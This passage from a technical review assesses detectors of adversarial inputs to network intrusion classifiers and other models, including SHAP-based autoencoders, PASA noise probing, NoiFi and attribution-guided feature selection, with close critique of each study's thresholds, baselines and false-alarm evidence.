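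3. Compute a SHAP vector for every clean and adversarial row with DeepExplainer, using a sample of clean training rows as the background.
4. Train an autoencoder on the clean vectors.
5. Flag any new row whose vector the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It can do this well only for inputs that follow the patterns in its training data. Suppose attribution vectors had two entries and, in clean traffic, the first was always twice the second. A single number would then be enough to describe any clean vector, so an autoencoder with one neuron in its middle layer could return (0.4, 0.2) unchanged. The closest it could come to (0.4, −0.2) is (0.24, 0.12).

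The detector's score is the squared distance between the vector z and its reconstruction A(z):

$$s(x) = \|z - A(z)\|_2^2 , \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau .$$

In the example, the clean vector scores 0 and the other scores 0.16² + 0.32² = 0.128. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 99th percentile of the scores on clean validation data, about 0.02. They use no adversarial inputs to train the autoencoder or choose the threshold, so their method, unlike AmI, doesn't need a different setting for each attack.

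The detector was tested on 10,000 clean inputs and 10,000 adversarial inputs from each attack, and compared with a baseline that used adversarial training.

| | SHAP detector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on clean inputs | 45 | 265 |
| Missed FGSM inputs | 52 | 1,023 |
| Missed PGD inputs | 0 | 790 |
| Missed DeepFool inputs | 96 | 3,351 |
| AUC (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool) | 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 | 0.990, 0.995, 0.969 |

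The SHAP detector caught at least 99% of the inputs from every attack, with a false positive rate of 0.45%. A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about 100 of 10,000 clean inputs, but it flagged only 45. Rounding the threshold to 0.02 may explain the difference.

Sharma and colleagues also report an "attack success rate" of at most 0.96%, which is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector missed. They do not report how many of them fooled the IDS, or the ε they used for FGSM and PGD. A large ε would make the altered rows easier to detect, so without this value the results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

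### Which attributions moved

Sharma and colleagues ranked the 39 features by their SHAP values in clean and adversarial traffic. Some of the ranks hardly moved, while others changed dramatically:

| Feature | Clean rank | FGSM rank | PGD rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ACK flag | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Total size | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| Average packet length | 22 | 6 | 11 |
| Time between packets | 33 | 2 | 4 |
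| Telnet | 37 | 33 | 10 |

Features that the classifier had almost ignored became important, and the ACK flag, which marks acknowledged packets, became much less important. An autoencoder that has learned the usual proportions between attributions should poorly reconstruct attribution vectors with these changes.

However, the values in each column of the SHAP table run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so Sharma and colleagues seem to have rescaled each column separately. The value for the time between packets rises from 0.001 to 0.50 under FGSM, but part of this rise may come from a fall in the attribution of the top feature, which the rescaling always sets to 1.

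The identical values for FGSM and DeepFool are probably a mistake in this table, not in the detection experiment. The detector missed 52 inputs from one attack and 96 from the other, so the inputs must have differed. DeepFool's effect on the ranks is unknown.

### False alarms on benign traffic

A more serious problem is that the autoencoder trains only on vectors from malicious traffic. A deployed detector would mostly receive benign traffic, and its false positive rate on that traffic is unknown.

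The rate could be very high. By completeness, the attributions of a flow add up to the IDS's output minus the average output on the background sample. If the output is a probability, it is close to 1 for malicious flows that the IDS labels correctly, so their attributions have roughly the same sum. An adversarial flow that passes as benign has an output below 0.5, so its attributions have a lower sum. The autoencoder has never trained on vectors with such a low sum and may reconstruct them badly for that reason alone. But a genuinely benign flow has an output near 0, so its attributions also have a low sum.

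The published threshold makes it possible to estimate how strong this effect would be. Suppose the autoencoder's reconstructions always have the sum that is typical of malicious flows. For a flow with an output near 0, the 39 reconstruction errors then add up to about −1. Their squares are smallest when all the errors are equal, so

$$s(x) \;\ge\; 39 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{39}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{39} \approx 0.026 ,$$

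which is above the threshold of 0.02. The detector would flag every flow that the IDS confidently labelled benign, whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

This argument could fail because an autoencoder can sometimes reconstruct vectors unlike those it trained on, and Sharma and colleagues may have scaled the attributions before using them. Still, the pattern of misses is consistent with the argument. DeepFool produced the most misses, and it stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the output near 0.5 and the sum less abnormal. PGD usually pushes the output furthest and produced no misses.

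The 45 false alarms do not show how often the detector flags benign traffic. If all the clean test vectors also came from malicious flows, as the description of the method implies, they contain no information about benign traffic. If they were instead drawn at random from CIC-IoT2023, where 2.3% of rows are benign, only about 235 of the 10,000 would be benign, and the 45 alarms could amount to as much as 19% of those flows. Running the detector on a few thousand unaltered benign flows would measure the rate.

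This error rate is also the most important one in practice. An attacker wants malicious traffic to pass as benign, so the detector mainly has to check flows that the IDS has labelled benign. On an ordinary home network, nearly all of those flows really are benign.

A different way of training the detector could avoid the problem. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) compare each input with clean inputs from the class that the classifier predicted. A detector trained this way would compare a disguised flood with benign flows, so a low output would no longer count as suspicious. The detector would have to find some other difference, which is harder than the task in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. Itzhakev and colleagues developed the method for tabular data in general, and their datasets cover Twitter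 users, intensive-care patients and video quality, not network traffic.

### What a simpler detector might achieve

Itzhakev and colleagues look for anomalies in both the SHAP values and the raw feature values. Sharma and colleagues do not compare the two, but their case for using SHAP depends on showing that an autoencoder does better with attribution vectors than with the 39 features, since attributions cannot add information to the input. They could also have tried a detector that uses only the IDS's output probability.

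A detector can do very well without attributions, at least under favourable conditions. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) trained a small autoencoder on the times between packets in traffic from IoT devices such as cameras and smart speakers. Like Sharma and colleagues, they set the threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on clean traffic. The detector raised one false alarm in 1,342 clean windows of traffic and missed 19 of 1,342 adversarial ones.

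Bunzel and Siwakoti had an easier task, because the attack changed only packet timing and they designed the detector with that in mind. The adversarial traffic also lost most of its effect on the IDS when they saved it as ordinary packet files, which round the times to whole microseconds. Many of the windows the detector caught would therefore not have fooled the IDS anyway. The study shows that a miss rate of about 1% does not prove that attributions were needed, though it does not show that raw features work as well as SHAP on CIC-IoT2023.

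Some adversarial rows should be easy to recognise without a trained detector. FGSM changes nearly every feature separately, so it can produce a row in which the average packet length exceeds the maximum. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) sets rules against such contradictions for four general network datasets and repairs the adversarial rows to obey them. With ε at 0.1, the repair reduced the success rate of FGSM from 63.7% to 51.5% and that of PGD from 74.6% to 58.8%. Part of the attacks' success therefore came from impossible values, which a defender could check for directly.

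The same study also provides some support for using attributions, because they shift substantially even when the altered row obeys the rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare attributions before and after FGSM and the repair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The most stable of eight attribution set-ups averaged only 0.45 over values of ε from 0.01 to 0.3.

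However, how much the attributions shift between runs depends on how the explainer works. In six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset that El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested, standard LIME gave the same top features in every run. When they made LIME sample its altered copies differently and keep to the rules, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. Such choices in the explainer, and any instability they cause, carry over to a detector trained on its attributions.

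### An unclear baseline

Sharma and colleagues contradict themselves about their baseline. They describe it as a model trained on adversarial examples made with FGSM, but a little later they write that both the baseline and the proposed detector are autoencoders trained "exclusively on clean data" and the corresponding SHAP attributions. Under the second description, the two models would be almost the same, and nothing would explain why the baseline did so much worse.

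If the baseline was an autoencoder trained on FGSM examples, the comparison was unfair. Such a model learns to reconstruct adversarial inputs, so their reconstruction errors are small and it fails to flag them. This may be why it missed more FGSM inputs than PGD inputs. If the baseline was an adversarially trained classifier, its misses are probably altered flows that it labelled wrongly. Labelling flows is a different task from detecting tampering, so the two columns of results would not be measuring the same thing.

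The baseline's threshold is also unclear. Its AUC of 0.969 on DeepFool means that it usually scored adversarial inputs higher than clean ones, yet it missed a third of the adversarial inputs. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

### Duplicates and the packet count

Duplicate rows in the dataset make the detector's performance harder to judge. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* finds that 54.8% of the valid rows in CIC-IoT2023 are exact duplicates of other rows, and Sharma and colleagues do not mention removing them. With a random split, the autoencoder may already have trained on many of the clean vectors used to test it, which would make the false alarm count too low.

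Careful data preparation can greatly reduce the overlap between training and test records. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) uses only the denial-of-service part of the dataset, and 1.4% of its test records exactly match a training record.

The classifier's reliance on the number of packets is also a concern. In clean traffic, this feature's SHAP value is 3.6 times that of the second-highest feature. Such reliance on one feature fits a wider pattern in the dataset. In the denial-of-service study, a single feature accounts for 57% of the importance in a tree-based model and 69% in a recurrent neural network.

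*Revisiting Network Traffic Analysis* (Vitorino et al., 2025) points out that CIC-IoT2023 uses fixed-size packet windows, while the other datasets it examines follow the definition of NetFlow, a common standard that groups packets by connection. If an operator used one window size for all traffic, the packet count would be nearly constant, and the classifier could no longer use it to separate the classes. If the operator used NetFlow, the packet count would have a different meaning. In both cases, the clean attribution vectors would differ from those the autoencoder learned, so the operator would have to retrain the IDS and the detector.

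An independent replication could resolve several of these questions and add the adaptive attacks that Sharma and colleagues' experiment lacks. None seems to have appeared since they posted their preprint in November 2025.

### Shapley values inside the intrusion detection system

The designs so far place a detector behind a separate classifier. *Robust hierarchical anomaly detection using feature impact in IoT networks* (2025) combines the two in one two-stage system. Its core is a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a small probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers. The first stage is a shallow check that catches obvious outliers. The second uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature affects the encoding.

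These attributions explain the autoencoder's internal representation rather than a benign-or-malicious classification. The system can therefore work without labelled network attacks, which are scarce for IoT devices. The problem with benign flows in Sharma and colleagues' design also need not arise, because the attributions do not depend on a classifier's output. The two stages could also save computation if the system calculated Shapley values only for flows that passed the first check.

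In simulations, the system detected almost 100% of adversarial attacks on the NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017 datasets without any adversarial training. The result is promising, but a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, as with AmI's 92%. Both datasets also describe general computer networks rather than IoT systems, and NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of a benchmark from 1999, before IoT devices were common.

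### Explanation drift in a recurrent IDS

In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) obtained much weaker separation than Sharma and colleagues. They used TON_IoT, a dataset of IoT network traffic with nine kinds of attack and a normal class. They trained two recurrent neural networks, an LSTM and a GRU, to read five consecutive flows and label the last one. Both were about 96% accurate on clean data. FGSM with ε = 0.1 reduced accuracy to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU.

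For each input, Maseno and colleagues computed SHAP values before and after the attack. They defined explanation drift as the average absolute change per feature:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} \big|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')\big| ,$$

where F is the number of features across the five flows. They also measured the overlap between the most important features before and after. A rule-based detector raised an alarm if the drift was high or the overlap was low. A second version used logistic regression to combine several such measures, including the largest single change.

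On 100 pairs of inputs, the rule had an AUC of 0.82 for the LSTM and 0.75 for the GRU. Logistic regression improved this to 0.88 and 0.87. When Maseno and colleagues applied the rule to 2,000 inputs with GradientExplainer, a faster SHAP method, the AUC fell to 0.70 and 0.73. At the thresholds they chose, the rule missed about 28% of the adversarial cases and wrongly flagged about 15% of the others. They call drift a useful supporting signal but not a complete defence.

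The drop partly shows how uncertain a result from 100 inputs can be. The change of SHAP method may also have contributed, and Maseno and colleagues did not test logistic regression on the larger sample. In their charts, adversarial cases clustered at medium levels of drift while normal cases spread further in both directions, which may explain why a simple threshold works poorly.

These modest results came from a test that a working IDS could not run, because calculating drift requires the clean original of every input, which the defender does not have. The smaller test also counted an input as adversarial only if the attack changed its label. FGSM had altered the other inputs too, but without success, so the test measured how well drift separates successful attacks from failed ones. Anyone with both copies of an input could make this distinction perfectly by comparing their labels.

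The larger test probably used the same definition. The precision, recall and specificity that Maseno and colleagues report imply that 37% of the LSTM cases and 47% of the GRU cases counted as adversarial, which matches the shares of inputs whose labels FGSM changed (37.4% and 47.0%).

The study is therefore better evidence about how attributions behave than about a detector. It shows that attributions tend to change differently when an attack succeeds, but with considerable overlap. Harmless changes can also change attributions. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* reports that small perturbations left the predicted class the same and the model's confidence nearly the same. In XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, they still changed which features ranked highest and how large the attributions were.

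Sharma and colleagues compare each attribution vector with a population of clean ones, so they don't need the original input. The defender can also do without the original by making a second copy of the received input with a little noise added and measuring how much the attributions change.

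## Detectors that add noise and measure the change

PASA (prediction and attribution sensitivity analysis), a 2024 detector by Bhusal and colleagues, compares each input with a noisy copy of itself. It measures how much the noise changes the classifier's output and the attributions.

### How PASA works

PASA starts by adding Gaussian noise to every feature of the input x, which gives a noisy copy x̃. The noise averages zero, and its standard deviation is a chosen fraction, called the spread, of the gap between the largest and smallest values in x. The classifier then processes both copies. PASA records the logits Z, the raw class scores that the network produces before it converts them into probabilities, and computes integrated gradients for both copies with the same baseline u. Finally, it adds up the absolute changes:

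$$\delta_1 = \|Z(\tilde{x}) - Z(x)\|_1 , \qquad \delta_2 = \|\mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x},u) - \mathrm{IG}(x,u)\|_1 .$$

Bhusal and colleagues call δ₁ prediction sensitivity and δ₂ attribution sensitivity. PASA rejects an input if either one falls outside a threshold learned from clean data. However, the evaluation part of their paper gives a different rule, which accepts an input if either measure is acceptable. If each threshold wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs, the false positive rate is between 1% and 2% under the first rule and at most 1% under the second.

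PASA would detect nothing on a linear classifier. In the three-feature example with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adding noise of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) raises the clean flow's score from 1 to 1.35 and the altered flow's from −0.4 to −0.05. Both scores rise by 0.35, and both sets of attributions change by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The same noise has the same effect on a linear model's output for every input, so PASA only works if the classifier is steeper at some inputs than at others.

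### Choosing the noise and the thresholds

The right amount of noise depends on the data, and Bhusal and colleagues find it by trial and error:

1. Start with a small spread.
2. Add noise to 5,000 clean training inputs and compute both measures.
3. Find the thresholds that give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on other clean inputs.
4. Test the detector on a validation set of clean and adversarial inputs.
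5. Increase the spread, repeat, and keep the value that detects best.

They chose a spread of 0.005 for MNIST, 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.35 for ImageNet and 0.0005 for network traffic. The published search for CIFAR-10 starts at 0.1 and moves in steps of 0.1, which would skip 0.15, so the actual search was presumably finer.

Bhusal and colleagues describe PASA as unsupervised and "attack agnostic". That is true of the thresholds once the spread is fixed, but step 4 uses adversarial inputs to choose the spread. In their published MNIST example, they compare spreads using several of the attacks they later use to evaluate PASA. It would be stricter to choose the spread using FGSM alone and then test the detector on the other attacks.

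### Why the effect reverses between datasets

Noise changes the logits and attributions of adversarial images more than those of clean images on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A defender therefore has to know whether to flag unusually large or unusually small changes.

The two-feature score 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab shows how both can happen. Adding 0.1 to a raises the score by 0.06 when b is 1 and by 0.05 when b is 0.5. An attack that lowers b from 1 to 0.5 therefore makes the input less sensitive to noise in a, and the reverse change makes it more sensitive. The direction of the change depends on whether the attack moves the input to a flatter or a steeper part of the model.

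Bhusal and colleagues attribute the difference to where images lie in the input space. MNIST images are simple and fill only a small region of that space. Clean digits are stable there, but noise can push adversarial ones out of that region. In more complex datasets, they argue, clean images tend to lie close to decision boundaries, where noise has a large effect, while adversarial images lie far from the training data, where a little more noise hardly matters. In support, they found that noise had even less effect on images produced by stronger attacks on CIFAR-10.

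The amount of noise may also contribute, since its spread was 30 times larger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. On MNIST, the noise was much smaller than the attacker's changes, so it measured the model's slope close to the image. On CIFAR-10, it was about five times the size of the weakest attack's changes and could have moved the image well past the boundary the attack had just crossed. Reporting the direction for both datasets at the same noise level would separate the two explanations, but Bhusal and colleagues do not do this.

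### Results on images

For each attack, Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on 1,000 clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly and 1,000 adversarial ones, and repeated the test ten times. They compared it with four other detectors that do not train on adversarial inputs. MagNet measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the image, and TWS adds noise and compares the output probabilities. U-LOO is ML-LOO without its training on adversarial examples. The table gives the average AUC over all attacks, with the best of the other four detectors in the last column.

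| Dataset and network | PASA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.94 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.79 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.79 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.81 | 0.77 (MagNet) |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.48 (TWS) |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.47 (U-LOO) |

These were good results for 2024, but they look weaker at a low false positive rate. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, PASA detected 82% of the Carlini-Wagner images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, 7% on the VGG network and 2% on MNIST. Excluding clean images that the classifier got wrong probably also improved the results, since many of them lie near a decision boundary and may react unusually to noise.

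On MNIST, PASA's AUC was only 0.58 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.55 to 0.62 for BIM, but 0.98 to 0.99 for PGD. BIM differed from PGD mainly in starting from a fixed point and taking 10 steps instead of 40, so PASA's success can depend on small details of the attack. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the low scores to MNIST's low resolution, which means integrated gradients are computed over fewer pixels. That does not explain why PASA did so well against PGD and FGSM on the same digits.

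PASA also did poorly against PGD with an L2 bound, which limits the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUC was 0.59, although the four rivals did worse, at 0.38 to 0.55. The L2-bounded changes were about 34 times smaller in overall length than those of ordinary PGD with the same ε. Bhusal and colleagues add that PASA does not work directly on patch attacks. Patch attacks change just a small part of the input, and an attacker who can only pad or delay packets may do the same, so this weakness could matter for traffic.

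### The two measures on their own

Bhusal and colleagues also tested each measure separately. The ranges below cover different attack strengths.

| Network and attack | Logits only | Attributions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 0.98 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.97–0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, FGSM | 0.77–0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.88–0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, PGD | 0.08–0.30 | 0.88–0.98 | 0.85–0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG, PGD | 0.51–0.89 | 0.51–0.81 | 0.61–0.90 |
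| ImageNet ResNet, PGD | 0.78–0.83 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.97–0.98 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the measure separates the two groups, but in the opposite direction to the one assumed. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the logits of FGSM images changed less than those of clean images, while the logits of PGD images changed more. The direction can therefore differ between attacks on the same network, and a one-sided threshold that suits one attack will miss the other. Setting a threshold on both sides would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

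Attributions made up for this on CIFAR-10, where they detected both attacks well. On ImageNet they tended to rank PGD images as less suspicious than clean ones, yet the combination still reached 0.97 or more. This could happen if the attributions mostly caught images that the logits missed. The exact figures are uncertain, because the test also gave an AUC of 0.38 for Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, while the main results give 0.58.

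### The traffic experiment

For network traffic, Bhusal and colleagues used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, which comes from the same institute as CIC-IoT2023. They merged all network attacks into one class, scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, and trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They report 99.04% accuracy, but list 80.18% for the same model in an appendix table.

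They compared PASA only with U-LOO. They considered feature squeezing (the fourth rival) and MagNet unsuitable because both were designed for images. TWS failed because noise hardly changed the output probabilities of a two-class model. Auto-PGD, the last attack in the table, is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.

| Attack | PASA | U-LOO |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.66 |
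| BIM | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.97 | 0.63 |

PASA did better here than on most of the image datasets. It detected the BIM and Carlini-Wagner attacks, which it had missed on MNIST. A row of flow features has far fewer entries than an MNIST image has pixels, which is another reason to doubt that low resolution caused those misses.

For traffic, Bhusal and colleagues report one AUC per attack instead of one for each attack strength, and they give no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. They also did not test the two measures separately on traffic, so the logits alone might have done just as well. They do not report how many of the clean flows were malicious, so the false alarm rate on benign traffic is unknown, as it is for Sharma and colleagues' detector.

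The attacks changed feature values directly, without checking that real packets could produce them, and PASA's noise has the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) checks eight arithmetic relationships in corrected CIC-IDS2017, such as bytes per second equalling total bytes divided by duration, and finds that they hold for every clean flow in the test set. Adding independent noise to each feature breaks these relationships, so PASA measures how the classifier reacts to flows that could not exist.

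Noise with a spread of 0.0005 can also be large compared with many flows, because one huge flow can set the scale for a whole feature. If the largest flow in the data carried 1 GB, this noise would typically add or remove about 500 kB, more than many flows carry in total.

Noise can also change a classifier's output on clean traffic. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes models that use only entropy features, which measure how varied the traffic is. On NSL-KDD, noise equal to 5% of each feature's standard deviation lowered the F1 score of one such model from 0.98 to 0.89. On two datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, the models relied on differences so fine that such noise erased them. If a classifier is this sensitive to noise on clean traffic, the detector's thresholds have to be loose,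 and more adversarial inputs will pass.

### Noise probing since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated PASA's traffic experiment. Most newer detectors still add noise but no longer use attributions. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a text detector, is an exception. It uses each word's importance to guide the perturbations and measures how stable the model's internal representation of the text is.

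A simple noise test can work well on medical images. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add Gaussian noise to X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs and measure only the change in the predicted probability. They flag an image if this change is larger than two standard deviations of the changes on clean images. Across three networks, three datasets and four attacks, the test caught 94.8% of adversarial images on average, with 3.0% false alarms. Like Bhusal and colleagues, they report results for the noise level that worked best.

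*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of inputs together instead of one at a time. It adds noise to each image and records how its internal features vary. It then compares the batch with a set of clean images, both on this variation and on how widely the features spread across each set. It repeatedly shuffles the two sets together and recomputes the difference to set a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at a chosen level.

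With a false alarm rate of 5%, USAD detected nearly every batch of ten PGD images from CIFAR-10. When only ten images in a batch of 50 were adversarial, it flagged 35% of batches. Batches would be easy to form from streaming traffic, but a few disguised flows among thousands of ordinary ones could go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test also responds to harmless changes in the data, such as those a new device might cause.

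*Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, presented by Shahriar, Wang and colleagues in June 2026, introduces NoiFi, the work closest to IoT sensing. NoiFi protects systems that use disturbances in Wi-Fi signals to recognise the movement of people or machines. An autoencoder estimates the clean signal, and NoiFi subtracts this from the input to isolate the noise. It then shuffles the noise five times and passes the original and shuffled versions through most of the classifier. Ordinary noise remains ordinary after shuffling, but an adversarial change loses the pattern that fools the model. NoiFi therefore flags an input if the classifier's internal features for the original noise are very different from those for the shuffled versions.

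NoiFi's AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00 on two datasets, one of human activities and one of robot-arm movements. With false alarms below 1%, however, it caught only 45% of FGSM inputs on the human dataset. Shahriar and colleagues point out that FGSM is a weak attack that often fails. But it fooled the classifier 72 times out of 100 in the white-box test, so NoiFi must have missed at least 27 of those 72 successful inputs.

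Shahriar and colleagues also tested different kinds of natural noise, which matters for real sensors. NoiSec, an earlier detector trained on Gaussian noise, had an AUC of 1.00 when the natural noise was Gaussian, but 0.94 with isolated spikes and 0.90 with short bursts. NoiFi stayed at about 0.98 or higher in all three cases. Applying NoiFi to network traffic would be difficult. The values in a Wi-Fi signal are all of the same type, but shuffling a flow's features would swap packet counts with yes-or-no flags.

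*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that adds no noise. It protects models that forecast energy use from a series of past readings. The detector splits the series into shorter ones, for example by taking the odd and even readings separately, and compares the forecasts from each. An attacker optimises the change to the readings for the full series, so it often affects each shorter series differently and the forecasts diverge.

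This removes the need to choose a noise level. Ma and colleagues set the threshold from clean data and a tolerated false alarm rate, such as 1%. The method needs a model that accepts inputs of different lengths, so it would not work with a classifier that takes a fixed row of 39 features. A genuine event that lasts for a single reading could also raise a false alarm, because it would appear in only one of the two halves.

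## Using attributions to select features and harden the classifier

A detector is meant to catch adversarial inputs but leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before. Attributions can also guide changes to the classifier. Papers on explainable defences often don't distinguish these uses from a much weaker one, in which an analyst only reads the explanations.

### Three roles for explanations

A defence can use attributions to test each input, as the SHAP autoencoder of Sharma and colleagues does. The defender can also use them to choose which features to remove or make less influential. Alternatively, the system can display them to an analyst while another method provides the defence. Explanations do not protect the classifier if deleting them would leave every output of the system unchanged.

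XC-TDF, an intrusion detection system for industrial control networks, explains its decisions in a separate module and does not use the explanations to harden the classifier. *Explainable and perturbation-resilient model for cyber-threat detection in industrial control systems Networks* (Izuazu, Nwakanma and colleagues, 2025) uses regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, to make the system robust to noise, and adversarial training to defend it against adversarial inputs. The system's accuracy was 100% on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, a dataset of industrial traffic, and 99.4% on Edge-IIoT. Any robustness the classifier has comes from its training, so it would keep that robustness without the explanation module.

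An analyst might still notice an odd-looking explanation and investigate. The analyst would then be testing inputs by hand, and only an experiment with analysts could measure how well that works.

### TXAI-ADV

Ojo, Krichen and colleagues (2024), in *TXAI-ADV*, present SHAP as part of a defence for consumer devices such as cameras and smart-home sensors. They took benign flows from CIC-IoT2023 and divided them into four parts. They left one part untouched and altered each of the others in a different way:

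- Noise injection adds random noise to the values.
- Outlier injection adds values far outside the usual range.
- Perturbation injection flips the sign of a value, multiplies it by a random factor, or adds or subtracts a small constant.

They then standardised the features, set aside 20% of the rows for testing, and used SHAP to measure the average importance of each feature for each class. Finally, they trained eight classifiers to recognise which of the four parts a row came from. The test set had 43,592 rows, split almost evenly between the classes. The table gives each classifier's overall accuracy and the percentage of each class that it labelled correctly.

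| Classifier | Accuracy | Perturbation | Noise | Outliers | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 96 | 85 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Meta-classifier | 93 | 98 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Deep neural network | 93 | 98 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Support vector | 92 | 98 | 70 | 99 | 100 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89 | 67 | 96 | 92 | 100 |
| Ensemble voting | 89 | 97 | 65 | 94 | 100 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 88 | 95 | 58 | 98 | 100 |
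| Logistic regression | 46 | 31 | 33 | 35 | 86 |

The multilayer perceptron is a plain feedforward neural network, and the meta-classifier combines the predictions of several simpler models. Most models made most of their errors on noise and perturbation, which is understandable because multiplying values by random factors is a kind of noise.

For a defender, telling altered rows from untouched ones matters more than naming the type of alteration. The perceptron mislabelled only one of the 11,109 untouched rows, and its published precision implies that it labelled fewer than 300 of the 32,483 altered rows as untouched. Logistic regression was no better than guessing at naming the type of alteration, but its precision and recall imply that it separated altered from untouched rows about 94% of the time.

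The alterations must have been easy to spot, because Gaussian naive Bayes, which ignores how features relate to each other, reached 88% on the harder four-way task. If the noise also affected yes-or-no features, such as whether a flow uses HTTP, it would have produced values like 0.37 that no real flow has. Ojo and colleagues do not report how large the changes were.

These results are about recognising randomly corrupted data. Ojo and colleagues did not use gradients or otherwise optimise the alterations against a model, and they did not check whether the altered rows would fool an IDS. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so an attacker who optimises a change can make it much smaller. A model that recognises large random changes may miss these smaller ones.

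The experiment also contains no network attacks, because every row began as benign traffic, which an attacker has little reason to disguise. Testing resistance to an adversary would require training an IDS, optimising malicious rows until the IDS classified them as benign, and then giving those rows to the perceptron. The perceptron might still help find faulty sensors or damaged records.

SHAP's contribution is unclear too. Ojo and colleagues say they used it to select the best features, but they do not list the features they dropped, and they say their assessment used 47 features. They also did not train the same classifiers without SHAP, so there is no evidence that it contributed to the 96%. They acknowledge that their narrow choice of attacks limits the results.

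### Selecting movements for mouse authentication

In an earlier study, *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2024) measured the benefits and drawbacks of feature selection in a system that recognises users by how they move a mouse. Each login consists of ten movements, and a neural network decides from their velocities whether the person is the valid user.

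In the simulated attack, a generator produces one movement to fool the network, and the attacker has to imitate it by hand. Qin and colleagues added random noise to the generated movement to represent human error. They trained a separate authenticator for each of 18 people and used three other people as attackers.

Their defence is a second network that selects between two and five of the ten movements for each login and hides the rest from the authenticator. It learns by minimising

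$$L = (1-\alpha)\,l_1 - \alpha\,l_2 + \beta\,l_3 .$$

Here l₁ is the authenticator's prediction loss when it receives only the selected movements, and l₂ is its loss when it receives only the others. Because l₂ is subtracted, the selector learns to leave out no useful movements. The last term, l₃, is the loss on adversarial logins, so the selector also learns to avoid movements that are easy to fake. The weights α and β set the balance between the terms.

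| Movements used | Accuracy on ordinary logins | Attacks rejected, selector unknown to attacker | Attacks rejected, selector known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no selector) | 91.3% | 4.8% | – |
| 5 | 85.1% | 46.3% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 80.9% | 65.8% | 30.3% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 67.4% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 72.4% | 38.4% |

Adversarial training reached 87.6% accuracy on ordinary logins but rejected only 19.5% of attacks. The selector did better against attacks at every setting, but with three, four or five movements its lead over adversarial training was not statistically significant if the attacker knew which movements it would choose. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between users. With two movements and an attacker who knew the selector's choices, the system rejected every attack on two users and none on three others.

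Much of the benefit may come from using fewer movements, whichever they are. If an attacker fakes one movement out of ten, a random selection of two has an 80% chance of excluding it. Qin and colleagues did not test random selection, but they did test a selector without the l₃ term. With two movements, it rejected 64.4% of attacks, already a large gain. Training on adversarial logins added eight percentage points, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

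### Removing harmful points from radio signals

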